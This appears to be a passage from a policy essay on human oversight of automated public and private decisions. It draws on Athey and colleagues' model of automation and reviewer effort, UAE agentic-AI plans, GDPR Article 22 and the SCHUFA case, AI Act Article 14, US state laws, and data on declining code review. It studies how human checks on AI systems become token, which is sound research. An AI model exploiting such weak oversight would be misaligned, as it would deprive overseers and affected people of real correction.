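- The principal's favourite is worth B to her and βb to the agent.
- The agent's favourite is worth αB to her and b to him.
- A harmful option costs both of them so much that neither would choose blindly.
- Leaving things as they are is worth nothing to either.

α and β have new meanings here, and each lies between 0 and 1. α is the share of her best result that the principal gets when the agent's preferred option is chosen, and β is the share of his best result that the agent gets when the principal's preferred option is chosen.

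With probability e, the agent finds out what the options are worth. Reaching e takes him effort g(e), and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The system finds out with probability E at no extra cost, and everybody knows E. It has no interests of its own, and it reports the principal's favourite option if it finds it. The principal first gives formal authority to the agent or to the system. The agent then chooses how hard to work. Whichever lacks authority reports what it has found, with proof, and the one with authority chooses.

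If the agent has formal authority, he picks his own favourite whenever he is informed and otherwise follows the system. The expected payoffs are:

- Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the system has formal authority, its finding settles the case whenever it has one, and the agent's knowledge matters only when it does not:

- Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

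The agent keeps working until a little more effort costs him as much as it brings in. When he has authority, being informed gets him b. Being uninformed still gets him Eβb on average, because the system may come up with an answer that he half likes. The gain from knowing is the difference, so he chooses the effort at which

g′(e) = (1 − βE)b.

When the system has authority, his knowledge is useful only in the share of cases where the system has found nothing, and the condition becomes

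g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

Both right-hand sides shrink as E rises, so a better system makes the agent work less under either arrangement. He works at least as hard with authority as without it, because β is at most 1. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as falling "asleep at the wheel". In the model, he checks less because checking has become less useful to him, not because he is lazy or gullible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would reduce his effort further.

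### Two examples

Let B = b = 1 and let effort cost e²/2, so that g′(e) = e. The agent's effort is then 1 − βE if he has authority and 1 − E if the system does.

In the first case, the agent likes the principal's favourite as much as his own (β = 1) and keeps formal authority. His effort e is 1 − E. The system's choice prevails when the system is informed and he is not, which happens in a share (1 − e)E = E² of cases.

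| Who settles the case | E = 0.5 | E = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The person, from what he found out himself | 50% | 10% |
| The system, because the person follows it | 25% | 81% |
| Nobody, and things stay as they are | 25% | 9% |

The person has the right to decide every case in both columns. If the principal gave that right to the system instead, the system's share of decisions would rise from 25 to 50 per cent in the left column. In the right column, where the system is better, its share would rise only from 81 to 90 per cent, so formal authority makes a difference in 9 cases out of 100.

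The principal has no reason to leave authority with this agent, since he works equally hard without it. That changes when the agent cares more about getting his own way. Suppose α = 0.9 and β = 0.5: the principal is nearly as happy with his choices as with her own, while he gets only half as much from hers. His effort with authority is now 1 − 0.5E, and the principal's expected payoff is

0.9(1 − 0.5E) + 0.5E² = 0.9 − 0.45E + 0.5E².

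If the system has authority, she gets

E + 0.9(1 − E)² = 0.9 − 0.8E + 0.9E².

Human authority is better for her by 0.35E − 0.4E², which is positive until E reaches 0.875.

| E | Principal's payoff if the person has authority | Principal's payoff if the system has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.924 | 0.952 |

At E = 0.5, the agent is informed in 75 per cent of cases if he has authority and in 50 per cent if he doesn't. Giving him authority reduces the share of cases that nobody understands from 25 to 12.5 per cent. The principal accepts choices that are slightly worse for her in return for this reduction.

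The crossing point is very sensitive to α. With β still at 0.5, the crossing point drops to 0.67 if α is 0.8 and to 0.25 if α is 0.7. Once α falls to two-thirds, the system should have authority no matter how weak it is. To use this result, an agency head therefore needs to know both how good the software is and how good her staff's own choices are.

The comparison also assumes that the agency has the system. Without it, this agent would make full effort and the principal would get 0.9, which is more than either arrangement gives her until E passes about 0.89. This result is partly due to the cost function, which lets an unaided person find out everything, something no real reviewer could do. But Athey and colleagues show that the problem can arise with other cost functions too. A better system can leave an institution worse off if its staff reduce their effort fast enough in response.

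### Making the system worse on purpose

If good software makes people inattentive, an institution might prefer less capable software. Athey and colleagues find that when the system has authority but still needs human help on the cases it cannot solve, a system less capable than the best available can be optimal. They call this "unreliable AI". When people have authority, the institution may even gain from "antagonistic AI", a system biased towards options that its staff dislike, because they will then work harder to find something better.

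Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, reports an example from Susan Athey, one of the model's creators. Hiring managers who favour people like themselves would be comfortable with software trained on their own past choices. Software trained to be fair would annoy them, and they might read every application closely so they could argue for the candidates they prefer over the ones it recommends. If the firm let the software overrule them, hiring would be fairer, but the managers would stop making an effort.

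Deliberately bad recommendations would be hard to defend in a benefits office, where some of them would reach applicants. The office could instead withhold the recommendation on a random share of files and have reviewers decide those alone. This milder version fits the model, where a lower E means that the system more often has no answer, not that it gives wrong ones. It could also make the decide-first arrangement work better. In the model, the agent already chooses his effort before he hears from the system, so showing him the recommendation later changes nothing if he knows it is coming and can copy it. He has a reason to read the file only if his first answer counts, as it would when the recommendation is withheld.

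### What the model leaves out

The system in the basic model either finds the right answer or reports that it has none, whereas the benefits office's software recommends an outcome even when it has no sound basis for one. In an extension, the system sometimes recommends an option that is worse for both sides than the agent's favourite, but Athey and colleagues do not work through a system that wrongly recommends the harmful option as the best one. If the system made such errors, the 81 per cent of cases in which the person follows it would include some that hurt everyone, and an attentive person would be more valuable than in the examples.

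In the model, the agent and the system also succeed or fail independently of each other. But a reviewer is more useful than her average success rate implies if she is best at the odd cases where the software fails, and less useful if she and the software rely on the same out-of-date income table. The model also leaves out the possibility that a reviewer loses her skill after years of agreeing with a machine. Agrawal and colleagues raise the possibility that judgement gets worse as one person oversees more kinds of situation, which would leave the machine with real authority over some of them.

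The model's largest omission, when applied to a public agency, is that it leaves out the public. Only the principal and her agent have payoffs, and neither loses anything by doing nothing. But when nobody understands an applicant's case, leaving it unpaid is not a neutral result for the applicant.

### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

Suppose tests showed that the system and the reviewers made equally many mistakes. There could still be good reasons to have a person decide.

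Some decisions are hard to undo. An office can restore a suspended bus pass in a day, so an appeal is enough, but it cannot give a family back the home it lost while an appeal was pending. A decision that could take away a family's home has to be checked before it takes effect. Being hard to undo is, by itself, a stronger reason to delay a decision and review it again than to involve a person. A 30-day notice period might protect the family better than a human reviewer who has eight minutes for the case.

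People have a more direct role when someone contests a decision. A person who has lost a claim may want to argue that the rule does not fit her case, perhaps because the "income" on her bank statement was a loan from her sister. She needs someone who can consider a reason the form has no box for and who has the power to act on it. An appeal that goes back through the same software with the same data does not give her that. The law in some places requires human involvement for reasons like these.

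The philosopher John Danaher went further in a 2016 article, *The Threat of Algocracy*, using "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms. He argued that because public decisions bind people whether or not they agree, good results are not enough to justify them. People must also be able to take part in the procedure and understand it. Algorithms make both harder, especially those that find patterns in very large data sets, so relying on them threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even if the decisions improve. Danaher modelled the argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

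Danaher considered two ways governments could respond to algorithms making decisions, and doubted both. They could resist by keeping algorithms out of such decisions, but would give up real benefits. Or they could accommodate the algorithms by having people review the output or giving people better tools for following it, but that works only while people can keep up.

Someone who thinks a procedure's legitimacy depends on its results will reject Danaher's starting point. If reviewers wrongly refused 40 claimants a day and software only 20, insisting on reviewers would deny 20 more people a day their money, and those people might not think a more participatory procedure made up for the loss. Another reply is that the old procedure was hardly open either, since claimants never took part in a reviewer's thinking and a reviewer's stated reasons may not be her real ones. Citizens mostly take part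 through elections and public consultation on the rules, and a published rule that software applies the same way to everyone may be easier to understand than the habits of five officials.

This last reply works well for a points table but much less well for a model that nobody in the office can explain. It also shifts the question to the rules. If participation happens when somebody sets the goals and thresholds, an analyst who moves a threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 without telling anyone harms legitimacy more than software that processes a renewal. Danaher's argument supports giving the public a say over those settings and an appeal to someone who can explain a decision and change it. It gives little support for requiring a signature on every file, because a reviewer who signs without reading adds neither participation nor understanding.

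### The United Arab Emirates: half of government in two years

All of these considerations sort decisions by how bad each error is, whether anyone can undo it and whether the person affected can answer back. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates instead announced a target of moving 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's statement *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said its purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they put the new standards into practice. The statement did not mention any kind of decision that should stay with a person.

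Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless in an opinion article that month. They argued that speed of adoption is a vendor's measure of success, while a government owes people a duty of care and an explanation. They added that an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, while a caseworker's mistake harms one person.

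In May the UAE Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The list grouped services by who uses them (citizens, residents, businesses and the general public), which does not show how much harm an error would do. Each ministry formed a team under its own minister to carry out the change and set targets. The first four federal AI agents covered procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* mostly describes them as helping staff, which is closer to recommending than to deciding.

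A design guide followed in August. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should explain the steps, get the user's approval before acting, let her object or correct mistakes, and pass exceptional cases to an employee with the full details. These steps protect someone who asks for a service, but they do less for someone the government refuses or investigates, because that decision doesn't depend on her approval.

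In October, Omar Al Olama, the UAE minister responsible for AI, told a panel in Dubai that officials had mapped all government services by risk. About 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI, and the government was not considering it for the other 30 per cent. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* quotes him calling any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line". He also described a "control tower" that logs what every federal AI agent does, with continuous audits by people and other AI systems. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he gave passport renewal as an example of a suitable low-risk task.

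So the choice is no longer purely one of quota, and if Al Olama is right it never was, because he said the mapping was the reason for choosing 50 per cent. However, TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*, a radio station's report from September, lists the survey and assessment of government services among the results of the project's first phase. The mapping may therefore have come after the target, though officials may have made an earlier map. The red line is also less firmly established than the target, since Al Olama stated it on a panel, whereas the Cabinet has repeated the percentage in formal decisions. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy the Cabinet approved in November keeps the 50 per cent and adds targets for cutting the time that operations take by at least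 half and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. WAM's summary does not list any decisions reserved for people.

By Al Olama's figures, ministries can meet the target without converting the risky services, but they have to convert about five in seven of the rest. What counts as converting a service is unclear. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists. If those services count, a ministry could reach 50 per cent with any of the four arrangements, including one in which officials still decide everything.

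Much of the automation already in use belongs to individual emirates, not the federal government. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's service platform renews certain licences automatically, and that Ajman completed a trade licence renewal with agentic AI in July. Such a service is low-risk when it approves a renewal, but crosses Al Olama's red line when it refuses one. A shopkeeper who cannot renew her trade licence cannot legally trade, and Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give the similar case of a migrant worker who loses his residency because the software could not read his employer's filings. Letting agents approve renewals and leaving every refusal to a person would separate the two outcomes, which sorting whole services into 70 and 30 per cent cannot do.

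## What the law requires of human decision-makers

Al Olama's red line is a statement of government policy, but the European Union has had a binding rule of this kind since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan clearly has such an effect.

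An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights, or if she has explicitly consented. A private lender will usually rely on the contract or on consent, and must then let her request human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A public benefits office will normally need a law that authorises the automation.

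Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an office can have a reviewer sign every recommendation and then claim that a person decided. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. On that reading, signing a file without reading it does not take the decision outside Article 22. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and an outsider can rarely tell which files a reviewer has read.

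### When a score is the decision

The formal decision-maker may also work for a different organisation from the one that runs the software, as in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase the data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative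 court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

SCHUFA was right that, formally, only the lender could grant or refuse the loan, but the judges looked at what the score did in practice. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges found the concept broad enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

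The judges also considered what would happen to someone like OQ if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. She has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. SCHUFA could refuse to give it because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the lender could not give it because lenders generally don't know how the score works.

The ruling allows credit scoring of this kind only under one of the three exceptions. If an organisation relies on a national law, that law must give people at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law met the conditions, because it regulated how firms use scores but not how they produce them. In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated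 decision used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

The CJEU attached legal duties to the party with real rather than formal authority. How far the ruling extends is less certain. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave to settle this. The answer might have been different if lenders had departed from a third of the poor scores, but the judgment sets no threshold for how often lenders must follow a score for it to count as a decision.

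The ruling also concerned three parties, whereas the benefits office runs its own system. The office cannot claim that another party holds the explanation, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker there. The argument based on the score's effect still applies. A claimant's lawyer could ask for the office's override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers do not follow, and argue that a rate near zero shows that the score determines the outcome. The office would have to answer that its reviewers had read the files and agreed, which would be hard to believe at 2.4 minutes per file.

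### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

The EU has not amended Article 22, but it may. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that would have loosened the contract exception. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the member states' first compromise deleted this change and left Article 22 as it was.

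By June the idea had returned, at least in the explanatory recitals of the Council of the EU's draft *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under that wording, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help a lender or insurer that wants to automate its refusals, but not the benefits office, which has no contract with its claimants.

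The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. In November, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the changes as proposals, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

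While the GDPR regulates decisions about people, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits and systems that score creditworthiness. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it only does preparatory work or does not materially influence the decision. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so the benefits office could not use it.

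Article 14 first requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

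The provider must then supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. In the benefits office, a reviewer would need to know that the system does badly on self-employed applicants, and to notice if refusals suddenly doubled.
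- Remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions it by name, especially for systems that make recommendations.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.62 is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know whether it is a probability of fraud, a probability of entitlement or a rank.
- Decide in any situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

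A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Most of these duties concern what the reviewer is able to do, so a provider can satisfy them with a well-designed override button even if reviewers never have time to use it. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the deployer (the organisation using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but neither article sets a minimum review time or requires a particular rate of error detection. There is also a duty to keep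 reviewers aware of automation bias, but experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that a warning is enough.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 along with the other rules for high-risk systems. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the one in the benefits office, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

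A separate EU law, the Platform Work Directive, protects people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) describes it as adding specific rules on oversight and review alongside the GDPR. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also protects the people who oversee the system from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including when they override the system. Article 14 has no such protection, even though a reviewer who expects trouble for disagreeing with the system is unlikely to override it.

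### Meaningful involvement in British law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

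The British statute includes the test of meaningful human involvement, which EU law leaves to guidelines, but Parliament did not define "meaningful". Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to require real scrutiny or to accept little more than a signature.

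Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. In the EU, a significant decision made without real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, such a decision is generally lawful if the organisation tells people about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An office that automates disability claims would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis for the decision together with a substantial public interest.

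Both systems give organisations a reason to exaggerate the human role. Suppose a reviewer signs a recommended refusal after only glancing at it. If the office claims the reviewer was meaningfully involved, the special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. If it admits that the system decided, the claimant gains the right to have a person intervene and listen to her. Benefits law often lets her appeal anyway, but an applicant for a private loan or job may have no other recourse.

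### American rules for particular decisions

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Some states have rules for particular kinds of decisions, and a few of these rules describe the human decision-maker's task more precisely than the European laws do.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether treatment is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

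Under this arrangement, a system may approve but only a person may refuse. The words "delay" and "modify" also cover repeated requests for documents and partial awards. The law still sets no minimum time for the doctor's review. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process concerned payment for care that patients had already received. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to disagree, so a rule about who signs denials would not have changed much.

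In September 2026 California also banned dismissals decided by AI alone. "Alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely", because a manager can forward a system's recommendation under her own name. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have addressed this by requiring a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as personnel files and supervisors' evaluations, when an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss or discipline someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

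California's privacy regulations contain a more general test of human involvement. Businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions about consumers or workers must meet it from January 2027. The test requires a person to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. The second requirement is the most demanding because the reviewer must do the analysis, not just have the power to act.

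State laws on public agencies have been less consistent. New York's LOADinG Act, as signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems to decide on public assistance without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and be able to approve, deny or modify any decision. Early in 2025, lawmakers narrowed the act, largely to an inventory of AI systems and disclosure of the tools that agencies use in employment decisions. California's SB 896 (2024) requires less. When a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about services or benefits, it must disclose this and explain how to reach a human employee, who may or may not be able to change the decision.

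### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these rules assume that a suitably placed person can correct the system. Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful", for example through training, explanations or the power to override.

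Green's first objection is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He cited experiments and studies of officials at work to argue that people often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and that explanations and training do not reliably help. A more demanding definition of "meaningful" does not solve this, because a reviewer with every power in Article 14 might still be unable to tell which recommendations were wrong.

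He also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the official who has the last word. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned somewhat like this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the defendant could not examine how the company calculated it. The judges had to receive written warnings about the score and could not treat it as determinative. Those conditions made the practice lawful, but they gave the defendant little protection if people are poor at discounting a score they have already seen.

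Green proposed moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. The benefits office would have to show that its reviewers catch wrongful refusals when they spend 2.4 minutes on each file. If they do not, the office could no longer present their signatures as a safeguard.

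This proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the system and can run the tests. But an elected council can approve a 300-page justification without understanding it, just as a reviewer can sign off on a file. An analyst could also move the threshold a year after the council approves the system, so the proposal works only if significant changes need approval as well.

There is a good case for keeping human review alongside automated decision-making. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out that correcting errors is only one of the jobs that law gives to people in automated systems. A person may also be there to justify a decision, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. They argued that lawmakers should decide which of these roles they want, because each needs a different design.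 For example, an official who hears appeals needs discretion and time with the claimant, while someone who has to stop a malfunctioning system needs an alarm and a switch.

Institutional approval cannot replace all of these jobs. A council that approves the benefits system will never hear from the woman whose "income" was a loan from her sister. A reviewer who speaks to her has information that the system lacked, so the reviewer's task is quite different from checking a stack of files for errors by their scores. Green's evidence counts most heavily against routine sign-off, and much less against a review that a claimant requests and brings new facts to. His proposal would still allow human oversight, but institutions could no longer assume without evidence that it works.

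### The person who carries the blame

A reviewer who cannot correct the system may still be responsible for its mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

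One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators believed the valve had closed, and their actions made the accident worse. Early accounts emphasised their errors. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Automation had reduced the pilots' everyday experience of flying. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and they suddenly had to fly by hand in difficult conditions they had rarely practised for.

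The person blamed for an automated system's accident sometimes did have the power to prevent it. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that reliable automation encourages.

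In the benefits office, the record of each decision names the reviewer but not the analyst who set the threshold, the manager who set the target of 200 files a day or the supplier that trained the model. Under the GDPR, the organisation, rather than the reviewer, is normally liable to compensate a claimant, so her legal exposure may be small. She can still lose her job after an inquiry that starts with who signed the decision. Recording the others' choices beside her name would make it harder to blame her for conditions she did not set.

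### A checklist for the reviewer's position

| The reviewer needs | What to check | Closest legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She can open the evidence behind a score, knows the system's weak points and can ask the claimant for facts | EU guidelines on Article 22; AI Act, Article 14 |
| Competence | She could decide the case without the system, and has training in its typical errors | AI Act, Article 26; California's SB 1120 |
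| Time | Her daily quota fits the work: at 24 minutes a file, 20 files and not 200 | None of these laws sets a minimum; "support" in Article 26 comes closest |
| Power to refuse | She can enter an outcome the screen does not offer, and the payment software carries it out | AI Act, Article 14; California's privacy regulations |
| Protection when refusing | Overrides do not count against her in appraisals, and agreeing is not the only way to meet her targets | Platform Work Directive, for platform work only |

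## Testing whether human review changes decisions

A reviewer can have the information, training and formal power that the law requires and still approve whatever the system recommends. An institution can measure whether this happens, and the easiest check is to compare the time she has for a review with the time it takes to do one.

### Whether there is time to review

The benefits office's reviewers would have 2.4 minutes per case only if they did nothing else for eight hours. Suppose meetings, breaks and phone calls take up two of those hours. Five reviewers then have 5 × 6 × 60 = 1,800 minutes a day, or 1.8 minutes for each of 1,000 cases. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, slightly less than the 24 assumed earlier, they can properly review 90 cases a day. Reviewing all 1,000 properly would take 56 people.

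If the reviewers pick their 90 files at random and make no mistakes on them, they catch 9 per cent of the system's errors. If they spend the whole day on the 300 recommended refusals, they can read 30 per cent of those properly but none of the grants. Some errors, such as a date of birth in the future, take only seconds to spot, so it makes sense to time the review separately for each kind of error.

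Reviewers who have too little time per case cannot be deciding most cases, but having enough time does not show that they are, because people tend to check less as a system improves, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. Software logs help a little, since they can record how long each file stays open and whether the reviewer looks at the evidence behind the score. But a file can stay open while the reviewer is away, so logs show more reliably that a reviewer neglected a case than that the reviewer considered it carefully.

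### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A programmer who wants to change a product's code submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

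By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
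| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed review, and they approved most of the extra pull requests without comment. They can still have reviewed those carefully, since a good change may need no comment.

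The company's usual measures of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the product, as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence about review, because reviewers who approved everything unread would also keep it high. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. If human reviewers had been stopping many badly broken changes and nothing had replaced those reviewers, reverts should have increased. They did not, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people can only revert faults they notice, and counting reverts misses faults that people patch instead and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

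The flat revert rate has at least three possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may never have caught many faults of this kind, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. Only a direct test of the reviewers could show which is right.

Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers had less attention to give to every change, whether AI or a person had written it.

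Review has also declined outside this one enthusiastic company with no limits on its AI spending. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments than human ones did, even though they merged faster. None of these counts measures whether a comment improved the code.

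### What an override rate leaves open

Very different offices could report the same override rate, such as 2 per cent, where reviewers depart from 20 of a day's 1,000 recommendations. The rate may therefore measure human influence less directly than it seems to.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, perfect review | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
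| Weaker system, a fifth of errors caught | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accurate system, misguided review | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

In the last row, the reviewers double the number of errors, and claimants would be better off without them.

Let ε be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and f the share of right ones that they overturn. If each case has only two possible outcomes, then

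override rate = εc + (1 − ε)f,

and review reduces errors only if

εc > (1 − ε)f.

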